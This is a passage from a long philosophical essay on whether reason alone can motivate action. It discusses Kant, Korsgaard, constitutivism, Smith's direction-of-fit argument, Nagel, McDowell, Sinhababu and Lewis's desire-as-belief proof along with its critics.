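Kant later argued, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), that no incentive can determine a person's will unless the person has taken it up into a maxim. Henry Allison named this the Incorporation Thesis. If it is true, the man goes into the house because he has made it his rule to satisfy his lust when he can, not because lust forces him. The idea is close to the Stoic doctrine of assent. It also supports Reath's view, because motives that need a person's endorsement do not win by strength alone.

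The thesis has the same difficulty with Leontius as the Stoics had. Kant would have to say that Leontius adopted the maxim of looking at the corpses even as he cursed his eyes for doing so. Kant does recognise weakness in people who have adopted a good maxim and find it too feeble when the moment comes. But it is not clear how a maxim can be too feeble if inclinations have only the power people give them. A Humean will also ask why the man took up one incentive and not the other. If he did so because he wanted to, the desire came first after all. Kant would say that the choice was free and has no further explanation.

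### Is respect one more passion?

A Humean can say that respect is a passion, since it is a feeling that moves people. Kant would accept the description but deny that it helps Hume, who claimed that reason alone never produces a new motive. If recognizing that an action is his duty by itself gives someone a feeling that moves him, then reason alone has produced a new motive.

Humeans have a better version of the objection. Humiliation can hurt only a man who already wanted to think well of himself, so reasoning has merely shown him that he is not what he wished to be. Kant partly admits this when he says that the feeling underlying our inclinations is the condition of respect, though the cause lies in reason. The distinction is fair, since a match needs oxygen to light but oxygen does not strike it. However, Hume could reverse it and call the wish for self-esteem the cause and the thought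 of duty only what directs it.

Kant also argues against those who, like Hutcheson, derive morality from a special moral sense. They picture a wicked man as tormented by what he has done. Kant replies that the man could not feel this torment unless he already recognised the authority of duty. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that people act rightly in order to avoid guilt. It has less force against Hume, who thought that disapproving of an action was itself a feeling and did not depend on an earlier judgement.

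### What Hume needs to show first

In her 1986 paper *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, Korsgaard tried to shift the burden of proof onto Hume. She distinguishes two doubts. The doubt about content is whether reason can tell people anything about what to do beyond how to get what they want. The doubt about motives is whether reason could move anyone even if it did. She argues that the doubt about motives has no force independent of the doubt about content.

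The woman in the earlier example wants to save her tooth and knows that only a dentist can save it, but does not ring one. Hume has to say that she doesn't really want to save it, or wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks she may simply be irrational. Rage, grief or illness may have kept her reason to ring from motivating her, but nobody would conclude that she had no such reason. Her case requires us to accept only that a reason must be able to move people in so far as they are rational.

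A Kantian can say the same about a man who sees that a lie would be wrong and feels no reluctance to tell it. His indifference shows that he has no reason to be honest only if we know that reason doesn't require honesty. So a Humean has to defend his doubt about content first. Korsgaard makes the same reply to Bernard Williams, who held that a person's reasons must connect with something in his existing motives. She says Williams may be right, but those motives may include a capacity, shared by all rational beings, to respond to what reason requires.

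In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Paul Russell argues that Korsgaard does not explain how pure reason moves people when she says that it does so in so far as they are rational. He compares her answer to a defence of the claim that cold flames can set things alight. Ordinary flames do this by being hot, so we would ask how cold ones do it, and it would be no answer to say that anything they fail to ignite is either damp or not flammable. Korsgaard compares being moved by a reason with being convinced by a sound argument, which needs no special psychological mechanism. Russell replies that believing something does not set a body in motion.

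Russell is right that Korsgaard's conclusion is conditional. If reason requires honesty, rational people can be honest because of it, but her paper doesn't show that any actual person is rational in this sense. The woman with the tooth is a problem for his comparison, though. She has the desire and the belief that play the role of heat in the Humean's explanation, and she still doesn't ring the dentist. If the Humean says that she must also be rational, he is relying on the same rationality whose workings he wanted Korsgaard to explain.

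### Norms for taking the means

Korsgaard pressed this point further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997, reprinted 2008). Most philosophers assume that we ought to take the means to our ends, and argue only about whether reason requires anything more. She argues that neither Hume's tradition nor the older rationalists can explain even this much. On the Humean view, if a person's end is whatever moves her most strongly, then whatever she does serves her end, so the requirement cannot guide her because she cannot break it. The rationalists treat the requirement as a truth to be known, so they cannot explain why knowing it should move anybody, which is Hume's old complaint.

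Korsgaard's solution is that a person binds herself. To will an end is to commit oneself to it, which differs from wanting it most at a given moment, and the woman with the tooth breaks that commitment when she does not ring. Korsgaard also concludes that reason could not require people to take the means to their ends unless it also required them to have certain ends. The first claim is persuasive, but the example of the tooth does not establish the second. The woman needs an end that she ought to stick to, but it could be one that she was never required to choose.

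In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Neil Sinhababu (2012) answers the charge that Humeans make irrationality impossible. He distinguishes a desire's strength as a lasting disposition from its force at a particular moment. A vivid picture of the drill may give the woman's dread of pain far more force than its lasting strength warrants, and she acts irrationally if she gives in to it. Humeans still have to explain why she ought to follow the lasting strength of her desires rather than their present force, and it is hard to see how another desire could settle that.

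Korsgaard now says openly that Kant misunderstood his own hypothetical imperatives, because he thought their power to move people came from inclination. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that her account makes his distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives incoherent and confuses instrumental norms with moral ones. The objection has some force against her reading of Kant. He wrote in the *Religion* that a being might reason brilliantly about how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that there was a moral law, and that no reasoning, however subtle, would produce that law if it were not already given within us. But even if she misreads Kant, her own view of reasons may be correct.

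### Norms from agency, and the shmagent

Korsgaard's positive view is that both imperatives come from what it is to act. An action is something a person brings about, so it has to be effective, and the hypothetical imperative requires that. It also has to be the person's own doing, not the effect of something working through her, so she must act on a principle that she herself accepts as a law. Philosophers call this kind of view constitutivism, because it derives norms from what constitutes action. In David Velleman's version, action aims at making sense to the person who acts.

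David Enoch attacked all such views in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, sets out the objection and tries to answer it. Someone who isn't trying to checkmate an opponent is not playing chess, and from this we can work out which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, the players should leave, whatever the correct move is. The rules of chess give a person reasons only if she has some reason to play. Similarly, Enoch says, someone could agree that agents must constitute themselves, or make sense to themselves, and still ask why she should be an agent. She may be content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the feature that gives rise to the norms.

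Korsgaard answers that nobody can quit agency the way a player can quit chess, since choosing not to act is also a choice. Silverstein replies that people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. Having to act in order to go to bed doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in an office in order to leave it doesn't make the office inescapable. Enoch adds that inescapability would not help, since someone falling from a great height cannot stop, but that gives him no reason to fall.

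Velleman has a better answer. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, for example when she is deciding whether to accept a general anaesthetic or to throw herself on a grenade to save her friends. But she is asking for reasons as an agent, so the norms of agency can settle her question, sometimes in favour of giving up her agency. A being outside agency would not be engaged in practical reasoning, so it could not be asking for a reason to act. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that constitutivists need not worry even if there is no reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could still give reasons to those who are.

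These replies seem to me to answer Enoch's question as he first put it, but only for a fairly thin notion of agency that covers anybody who deliberates and asks for reasons. The witness who gives false evidence is certainly an agent in that sense, since he wants to live, thinks about how to do so, and acts accordingly. Korsgaard has to say that his action is defective as an action, because nobody can fully make his own a principle that puts self-love above morality. A critic can agree that deliberating commits the witness to acting on principles he accepts, but deny that it commits him to principles he could will for everyone. Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant never proved this connection between governing oneself and being moral, and her own argument in *How We Can Be Free* takes it as a premise.

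## Anscombe's shopping list and whether every motive contains a desire

Hume appealed to experience to show that reasoning alone does not move people to act, and Kant thought experience could never settle the matter. Many later Humeans have used an argument that relies very little on experience: to act for a reason is to have a goal, and to have a goal is to have a desire. The argument grew out of Anscombe's story about a man with a shopping list.

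In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists will be identical. But if both lists say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list. The shopper can't correct his that way, because his mistake is in what he bought, so he has to go back to the shop.

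According to *Intention* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe was comparing thought that guides an action with thought that only describes what is there. Later philosophers developed this comparison into a general contrast in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, points out that this adds a lot to Anscombe's example. If a man's list sends him round Oxford for shark-fishing tackle, which nobody there sells, the mistake is in the list. And if someone wants rain and the day stays dry, the dry weather is not a mistake.

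### Smith's argument from goals

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that *p*, for instance that there is butter in the house, tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive the same perception and disposes the person to make *p* true. A man who finds the butter dish empty stops believing there is butter, but if he wants there to be some, he goes on wanting it and sets off for the shop.

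Smith then argues as follows:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

When Ruth sold her diesel, she was trying to bring something about, perhaps cleaner air on her street. Learning that the air was dirty led her to go to the dealer rather than give up this aim. By Smith's test she had a desire, whatever it felt like.

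Philip Pettit objected later that year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides and had given no argument that would settle it. Even if Smith's conclusion is right, Ruth's desire may itself have come from a belief, and then Hume would have been wrong about what reasoning can do.

### What counts as perceiving that not-p

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, attack Smith's test itself. If perceiving that there is no butter includes believing it, Smith has used belief to explain what belief is. In his later book Smith therefore wrote of a perception "with the content that not p", which a person can have while thinking it an illusion. But this version gives the wrong results. On a hot day an experienced driver sees what look like puddles ahead and has no tendency to stop believing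 that the road is dry. The test also fails for some desires. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win until they begin to lose, and then she supports another team. By Smith's test she never wanted them to win, and only believed that they would.

Smith had called his account rough, so a few odd cases need not refute it. Sobel and Copp doubt that anyone can repair it, because it requires a state that removes beliefs exactly as a contrary belief would, without being a belief. They also consider allowing any state with the opposite content to play this role, but then desires would fail the test as well, since someone who is content never to have seen Paris may lose her desire to see it. They conclude that beliefs and desires probably differ in many ways, and that "direction of fit" may be no more than a helpful metaphor. Humeans can accept that, since they need only some difference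 between the two states. But Smith's argument also requires that no belief could amount to having a goal, and a loose collection of differences doesn't guarantee that.

One can also read direction of fit as a norm, on which a belief *ought* to change when the facts are against it but a desire need not. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) recommends this reading to Humeans but warns that Kantians can accept it too.

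Gibbons finds it hard to think of a case in which Smith's test works. Someone who wants to eat soon and learns that she won't doesn't keep trying to eat soon. At most, she comes to want to eat fairly soon. Beliefs can shift in the same way, as when someone finds that a friend is not at home and concludes that she will be home soon. Gibbons overstates the trouble, because the man with the empty butter dish does go on wanting butter. But his further point doesn't depend on this. If Humeans say that the real difference is that desires dispose people to act and beliefs don't, they are stating their theory, so they cannot also use it as a premise in arguing for that theory.

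The argument also requires "a state that the world must fit" to mean the same thing in each step. If it means any state that sets a person to bring something about, step 2 is safe, but step 3 counts a belief as a desire whenever the belief sets a person to do so. If it means a state like thirst, which no evidence removes, step 3 is more plausible, but an opponent can deny that everyone with a goal is in such a state. Arruda (2019) argues in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* that Humeans who try to handle apparent counterexamples end up conceding that desires move people through features they merely happen to have, not through their direction of fit. If that is so, direction of fit gives no reason to think that beliefs could not also happen to have such features.

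### Nagel and tomorrow's milk

Thomas Nagel had already accepted, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), that people who act on purpose always have a desire to do what they do. He distinguished desires that come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we reach by deciding that there is reason to do something. If seeing that her exhaust harmed children moved Ruth to sell, then on Nagel's view it follows that she wanted to sell, but this desire does not explain why she was moved.

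He compared this with logic. A woman who draws a conclusion from two premises accepts the rule that lets her infer it, but the rule isn't a third premise. If it were, she would need another rule to apply it, and so on forever. Similarly, a person may respond to reasons without having a desire to respond to them.

Nagel's main example is prudence. In Gibbons's version, you don't want any milk now, but you believe that you will want some tomorrow and won't feel like going out for it then. So you go to the shop today. Nagel thinks that your belief about tomorrow can motivate the trip without depending on any present desire. He argues that a reason you will have tomorrow is already a reason to prepare today, because you last through time and today is only one of your days. On his view, someone who didn't care about tomorrow would be failing to see it as just as real as today.

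Humeans answer that most people have a standing desire for their later wishes to be met, and that the milk buyer acts on it. Smith, as Gibbons reports him, adds that the milk buyer has a normative reason, not a motivating one. Gibbons finds this puzzling because Smith defines normative reasons as facts about what would be desirable, yet the buyer's belief about tomorrow makes the trip reasonable even if the belief turns out to be false. This is a good objection to Smith's classification, but it does not count against the Humean appeal to a standing desire.

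The problem with the standing desire is that the best evidence for it is often the shopping it is meant to explain. Nagel's view has difficulty explaining people who don't prepare for the future. A smoker of twenty may know what he will want at sixty and not care. Nagel has to say that the smoker doesn't fully grasp that the man of sixty will be him. A Humean can say that the smoker grasps this and is indifferent, which seems truer of most young smokers. But this doesn't show that people who do prepare need a desire to get them started, and Nagel's claim was about those people.

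### The virtuous person's way of seeing

John McDowell went further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that a virtuous person has something like a perceptual capacity for noticing what a situation requires. Suppose a guest at a party is standing alone while other people joke about her accent. A kind host sees this and goes over to talk to her. For McDowell, the way the host sees the situation is enough to explain what she does. The host's husband might know every fact she knows and stay where he is, but McDowell would say that he doesn't see those facts as she does, so his indifference isn't evidence that she has a desire he lacks. On McDowell's view, her way of seeing the situation also silences the attractions of the amusing conversation she is leaving. They don't count as reasons at all, so she doesn't weigh them against the guest's trouble.

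Smith answers that the host goes over reliably because she is virtuous, and that being virtuous includes having certain desires. Smith thinks that depression and weakness of will can take away someone's motive while leaving the insight intact, which couldn't happen if seeing the situation were enough to motivate her. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, objects that Smith merely asserts this. Clinical studies find that depressed people think as well as feel differently, so a depressed host may no longer appreciate the guest's trouble as she used to. But the distortions Bromwich describes are mainly irrational thoughts and an unduly bleak view of oneself, one's surroundings and one's future. These make it plausible that a depressed host would think herself poor company, but they don't show that she would fail to see that the guest was unhappy.

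Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, argues that a Humean view captures the experience of moral deliberation better than McDowell's does. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, gives an example of how this might work. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and friends drop by on their way to a party. He is sorry to miss it but never seriously considers going. Sinhababu thinks that an aversion to breaking his promise moves him. On this account, the aversion stays calm because he is sure he will keep the promise and so never vividly imagines breaking it. The same thing happens when no duty is involved. Someone who has paid for a Thursday flight and then hears of a Friday party doesn't weigh the two. This is a good reply to McDowell because it shows that an option can drop out of consideration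 for people who are not being virtuous.

### Beliefs that are also desires

If a way of seeing can move someone on its own, perhaps it is both a belief and a desire, a state philosophers call a "besire". Smith called besires "plain incoherent", because the same state would have to both disappear and persist when a person perceived that not-*p*. David Lewis used a mathematical proof against a related idea, that a desire is a belief about what is good.

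Bromwich replies that the two dispositions can concern different things. A woman who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. In his lecture notes, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (2009), Richard Holton makes the same point about the belief that racism is wrong. He thinks this leaves Smith with a weaker argument, that besires explain nothing that separate beliefs and desires can't. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* offers Humeans another reply. Even if some beliefs have both directions of fit, only the dominant one gives a state its character and function.

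Bromwich goes on to argue that every belief can move people without a separate desire. In her example, Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, and she later says she hadn't realised that any sea turtles were at risk. We would doubt that she had the belief at all. That seems right, but Bromwich has to add that Margot has no wish to be dishonest. If Margot wanted to mislead her colleague, we would expect her to shake her head even if she had the belief. What the belief leads her to do seems to depend on what she wants, as the Humean claims.

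### Roberta and the textile workers

Since Smith's conclusion allows beliefs to produce desires, Sinhababu defends a stronger theory in two parts:

1. Every action needs a desire, and needs no other state of mind except a belief about how to satisfy it.
2. Reasoning can produce or change a desire only if there was already a desire among its premises.

He calls the second principle "Desire Out? Desire In!" and says that without it reason would look like the master of the passions. He claims only that both principles are true of human beings, not of every possible agent. Even so, someone who accepts his theory can't accept the usual versions of cognitivism and judgement internalism together, which Smith had hoped to do.

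Stephen Darwall had already described an apparent counterexample in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware of poverty elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from brown lung disease and low wages, and whose employers use violence to keep unions out. She is shocked and dismayed, and when someone proposes a boycott of one of the companies, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets. Darwall says that awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that whatever desire she had after the film came from that awareness.

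Sinhababu thinks Roberta's feelings suggest instead that she had always wanted other people not to suffer. People feel displeasure when something they want turns out to be less likely than they thought, or when they vividly picture its opposite. Roberta's dismay is what we would expect if she already had this desire and had overestimated how happy other people were.

Darwall doubts that Roberta came to the film with a general desire to relieve suffering and saw an opportunity to satisfy it. Sinhababu agrees that she saw no opportunity, since seeing one would have pleased her. He thinks she had an aversion to other people's suffering, and would have been just as glad if somebody else had stopped it. Darwall also says people with a desire tend to think about its object and look for ways of achieving it, which Roberta had never done. Sinhababu answers that he strongly wants his mother to stay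 safe, yet hardly ever thinks about it, because he knows she is healthy and careful. If he learned that she was in danger, he would think about little else.

He then imagines a man called Pinkerton who sees the same film and pictures the workers' lives just as vividly. Pinkerton despises working-class people and is somewhat sadistic, so he looks for a summer job helping the employers break the union. This shows that imagining suffering does not motivate everyone in the same way. Darwall could still say that Roberta recognised the workers' suffering as a reason to help them and Pinkerton failed to, and that this difference need not lie in what they wanted beforehand.

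Sinhababu's argument from Roberta's dismay has a gap. If she began to care while watching the film, she would have felt dismay as soon as she cared, so her dismay shows only that she cared by then. Evidence from before the film would better show that she already cared. Perhaps she had cried as a child over a story about a hungry family. Many children do, which makes the Humean account of Roberta easy to believe, but Darwall needs only one person who began to care by learning the facts.

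To close the gap, Sinhababu appeals to simplicity. Everyone accepts that people have desires such as hunger, thirst and lust, which reasoning does not create. If such desires can also explain Roberta, we do not need a further process in which beliefs alone produce a motive. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) argues that this kind of reasoning has several problems. One question is how to count processes. Joshua May holds that anti-Humean views are just as simple. Sinhababu replies, in *Humean replies to Regard for Reason* (2019), that we should tell processes apart by the states they connect. Counted that way, a step from a belief to a desire is an extra process. But if reasoning is one process whatever it starts from, the anti-Humean view does not add one.

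Gibbons thinks we should ask which steps in thought are reasonable. Taking an umbrella because it is raining is reasonable only given other states of mind, such as a wish to stay dry. But if someone takes an umbrella because she believes she ought to, her reasoning seems to leave nothing out. This argument is persuasive about what it is reasonable to do. Sinhababu can reply that his theory concerns what happens in people's heads, and that people may need a desire in order to take even a reasonable step.

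### Can the theory fail?

Mark Platts complained in 1979 that the Humean theory, which holds that every motive contains a desire, was either "phenomenologically false" or "utterly vacuous". *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* explains his dilemma. People often do what they think desirable without feeling any desire to do it, so the theory is false if a desire is something we feel. If "desire" just means whatever moved them, the theory is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

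Smith replies that people can have desires they don't feel or know about. He imagines a man who always buys his newspaper at a stand with mirrors and sincerely denies that he likes looking at himself. When somebody takes the mirrors away, he loses his preference for that stand. The example answers the charge of falsehood. It also suggests how a Humean could avoid emptiness, because the man's lost preference is evidence of his desire beyond the fact that he bought a newspaper.

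Sinhababu offers more evidence of this kind. On his account, desires dispose people to act, direct their attention, grow stronger when people vividly imagine what they want, and bring pleasure or displeasure. Positive desires bring delight or disappointment, while aversions bring relief or anxiety. So T. M. Scanlon's example of someone who has "no desire" to give a friend bad news, but does it anyway, need not refute the theory. If she acts from an aversion to leaving the friend uninformed, she should be anxious beforehand and relieved afterwards, and we can check whether she is.

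Holton mentions a harder case, a man who turns on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. If the man would not even be anxious when somebody stopped him, Sinhababu would have to deny that the man acts intentionally or admit that he acts without a desire. Holton adds that intentions also seem to move us, though we control them in a way we don't control desires.

So the theory could prove false if Humeans stick to a definition like Sinhababu's. It becomes much harder to test once they allow that a desire may lie dormant for years, as Roberta's supposedly did, and that people may misjudge how strongly they are motivated. Some severely depressed patients say they badly want to do things but have no motivation to do them. Humeans reply that the motivation is there but too faint for the patients to notice. That may be true, but if Humeans can always give such replies,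 they could explain away any report.

In the broad modern sense of "desire", the claim that every action needs a desire is safe but not very informative. Gibbons says it amounts to saying that reasons which involve desires involve desires. The principle "Desire Out? Desire In!" is more interesting, because even in the broad sense it is an open question whether a desire must exist before the reasoning starts. A Humean could make this principle safe too, by counting Roberta's readiness to be moved by suffering as a desire she already had. But a readiness to be moved by certain facts is close to what Nagel meant by responding to reasons, and he denied that it had to be a premise in anyone's reasoning.

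## Lewis's proof against treating desire as belief about the good

In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), the American philosopher David Lewis, who sided with Hume, describes a case that challenges his own side. Your philosophy department has to choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend and good company. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. Your belief about what is good seems to have overcome your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are cold. You also wanted to hire the best candidate, and that desire moved you although it gave you no pleasure.

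An opponent can accept this and suggest that the cold desire may just be your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Smith had used direction of fit to argue that no state is both a belief and a desire. Lewis instead used the mathematics of rational choice to try to prove that no rational person's desires could always match such beliefs.

### Belief and desire as numbers

Decision theory represents how strongly a person believes something by a credence, a number from 0 to 1. If you think Meane is as likely as not to get the job, your credence is 1/2. The theory also assigns a number to how much you want something. In Richard Jeffrey's version, which Lewis used, this number is the average value of the ways the thing could come about, each weighted by how likely you think it is given that the thing happens. Suppose you think that hiring Meane would bring either a productive colleague, which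 you value at 1, with probability 3/4, or a long feud, which you value at 0.2, with probability 1/4. Then you want Meane hired to degree (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0.2) = 0.8.

When you learn something, you drop the possibilities it rules out and raise your credences in the rest in proportion. Your credence that a die will show six is 1/6. If you learn that the number is even, three possibilities remain and your credence rises to 1/3. That 1/3 is your conditional credence in a six given an even number, written P(six | even).

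Lewis calls his target the desire-as-belief thesis. It holds that for any proposition A, a rational agent's desire for A equals her credence that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

If desire is belief about the good, then when you are 80 per cent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you want it to degree 0.8. Lewis simplifies by treating things as either good or not, and by measuring desire on a scale from 0 to 1. The degrees of desire and belief must stay equal as the agent learns things, because on this view the desire is the belief.

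### The proof

Lewis's first proof was complicated, and he gave a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999). It goes like this:

1. Suppose that V(A) = P(A is good) for a rational agent, whatever she learns.
2. Learning A does not change V(A). V(A) is an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely they are given A, and learning A leaves those weights alone.
3. Once she has learned A, her credence that A is good is P(A is good | A), so by the thesis this is now V(A).
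4. V(A) has not changed, so P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" are independent, and learning that A is true tells her nothing about whether it is good.
5. She must therefore keep them independent whatever she learns, but ordinary learning can destroy their independence.
6. So a rational agent cannot satisfy the thesis, except in trivial cases, such as when she has already ruled out some combination of the two.

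To see how step 5 works, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Meane will get the job and a 50% chance that this would be good, and you treat the two as independent. Then someone who knows whether each is true tells you only that at least one of them is.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
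| Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that it would be good for Meane to get the job has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But the two rows in which Meane gets the job are still equally likely, so your credence that it would be good, given that it happens, is still 1/2. The thesis therefore implies that you now want Meane to get the job to degree 2/3, while steps 2 and 3 imply that you want it to degree 1/2.

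In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out that it doesn't help to say that desire only roughly matches belief, or is proportional to it, because the gap between the two can be large. If the two credences start at 1/10 instead of 1/2, the same news raises one to about 0.53 and leaves the other at 0.1.

### A norm for rational people

Ruth Weintraub pointed out that the thesis is interesting only as a claim about rational agents, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) report in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. Ordinary people obviously want things they don't believe to be good. But a norm for rational agents doesn't explain what motivates people. A Humean can accept that rational people want what they think good but hold that the belief and the desire are separate states, so less rational people may have one without the other. Smith said explicitly that Humeans need not deny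 that reason can require certain beliefs and desires to go together. So even if the thesis were true, Hume could be right about what moves people.

Bradley and Stefánsson add that the proof, if it works, is also a problem for some Humeans. The algebra doesn't depend on what "good" means. If we replace "A is good" with "A would satisfy my considered desires", the thesis becomes a rule that many Humeans would gladly accept, and Lewis's proof counts against it just as much.

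### Does learning A leave its value alone?

Several replies reject step 2. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), suggest that an anti-Humean could replace Jeffrey's theory, which values an action by how good the news of it would be, with causal decision theory, which values it by what it would bring about.

Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box would be better news, but your choice can't change what is already inside, so causal decision theorists take both. Suppose your credence that the million is there is 1/2. On the causal measure, taking both boxes is worth $501,000. If you then learn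 that you will take both, you will conclude that the closed box is almost certainly empty, and the value of taking both will fall to little more than $1,000. Learning A can therefore change the value of A, so step 2 of the proof fails.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that this mostly fails. *Learning* that you take both boxes changes the causal value of taking them, but merely *supposing* that you take them leaves that value unchanged, because supposing it a second time adds nothing. On two common versions of causal decision theory, supposing and learning are equivalent for an agent who knows the relevant chances or causes, so Lewis's contradiction returns. Another version avoids the contradiction but gives bad advice. Say you can either take one sweet or play a game in which you toss a coin a great many times. If you play, you get two sweets, unless every toss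 lands heads, in which case you go to hell. That version can treat "it wouldn't land heads every time" as simply true, give hell no weight, and recommend playing.

Bradley and Stefánsson attack step 2, which they call Invariance, within Jeffrey's own theory. On the usual reading, Jeffrey measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Something you already know for certain is not news, so its value is fixed at a neutral point, usually zero. Suppose your credence that Meane will get the job is 0.5, and you value the news that Meane got it at +1 and the news that Meane didn't at −1. These values average to zero, as the theory requires. If your credence rises to 0.9, the values have to become +0.2 and −1.8 to keep the average at zero. Once you are certain, the good news has a value of zero, so learning A has changed V(A). Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Symposium* when he says that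 people desire only what they do not have.

Lewis could answer that V should measure how good things would be if Meane got the job, not how pleased you would be to hear of it. The difference between your two values stayed at 2, and only the zero point moved. According to Stefánsson's earlier paper, *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. So it isn't clear whether Lewis misused the theory or chose one of two things it could measure.

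Giving up Invariance also creates a problem. If your desire for Meane to get the job falls to neutral once you know it has happened, the thesis implies that your confidence that this is good must fall to the same level, which is hard to believe. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers shift, while the ranking of outcomes from better to worse stays the same. This is reasonable for a scale of goodness, but the simple thesis is about the belief that something is good, and people do not become less sure that an appointment was good because it has been made.

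### What people can learn

Williams thinks questioning step 5 is more promising. The news in the example is peculiar because it mixes a fact about who gets the job with a judgement about whether that would be good. Even someone who thinks all learning works by the rule for updating credences can deny that every proposition is something a person could learn on its own.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, build a model along these lines. They separate facts from values, make credences about facts independent of credences about values, and apply the thesis only to factual propositions. Learning a fact then never changes anyone's view of what is good, so the equation and Invariance both hold.

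But reading a fact about children's lungs led Ruth to think it would be good to sell her car. To fit her into the model, we have to apply the thesis only to complete descriptions of the facts, such as a world in which diesel exhaust harms children and she sells the car. Bradley and List think this is the least objectionable form of the thesis. It preserves the equation, but it no longer covers the belief that seemed to move Ruth, which was that selling would be good.

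Bradley and List think Invariance loses its appeal when facts and values depend on each other. Someone who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting may hope that jumping counts for more in judging athletes. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres, she might hope that sprinting does.

### Letting "good" change with the agent

Lewis assumed that "A is good" stands for the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit observe that the proof fails without this assumption. On some theories, "it is good that Meane gets the job" means roughly "I approve of Meane's getting the job", so its content depends on the speaker. When your credences change, the sentence may express a different proposition, whose probability can still match the strength of your desire.

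Lewis had foreseen this and thought it too easy. If you want Meane to get the job to degree 1/2, and your credence that a certain coin will land heads is also 1/2, then that credence equals your desire, but nobody would call it a belief about the good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories choose the proposition in a principled way. For example, many consequentialists say that the right action is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own beliefs. On this view, what is good may be the same for everyone, but which action is right can change as the agent learns.

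They also consider the worry that if "good" means "what I approve of", two people who argue about Meane are each reporting their own attitudes and do not contradict each other. They reply that people who assume they are alike will go on arguing because they will treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. I think this reply helps an opponent of Hume less, because a belief that I approve of something is about an attitude I already have, and it is hard to see how the belief could have produced that attitude. The consequentialist version avoids this difficulty.

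### Expected goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson think Lewis's proof fails, but they offer a simpler argument against treating desire as belief about the good. In their example, you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. You are 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob. You want both saved about twice as much as you want Ann saved. If how much you want something equals how sure you are that it would be good, you would have to be 190 per cent sure that saving both would be good. To avoid this, a defender of the thesis would have to say that you should be less than 50 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good.

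The trouble is that saving two people is not more *certainly* good than saving one, but better. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that allows for this. A rational person wants something to a degree equal to its expected goodness:

V(A) = the sum, over every degree of goodness g, of g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

Suppose a world where both friends live has goodness 2, a world where only one lives has goodness 1, and a world where neither lives has goodness 0. If you launch the lifeboat, your credences in these outcomes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Your desire to launch it should then have degree 1.0 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.3. These credences are conditional on launching the boat, so learning that somebody has launched it leaves them unchanged, and Lewis's independence problem does not arise.

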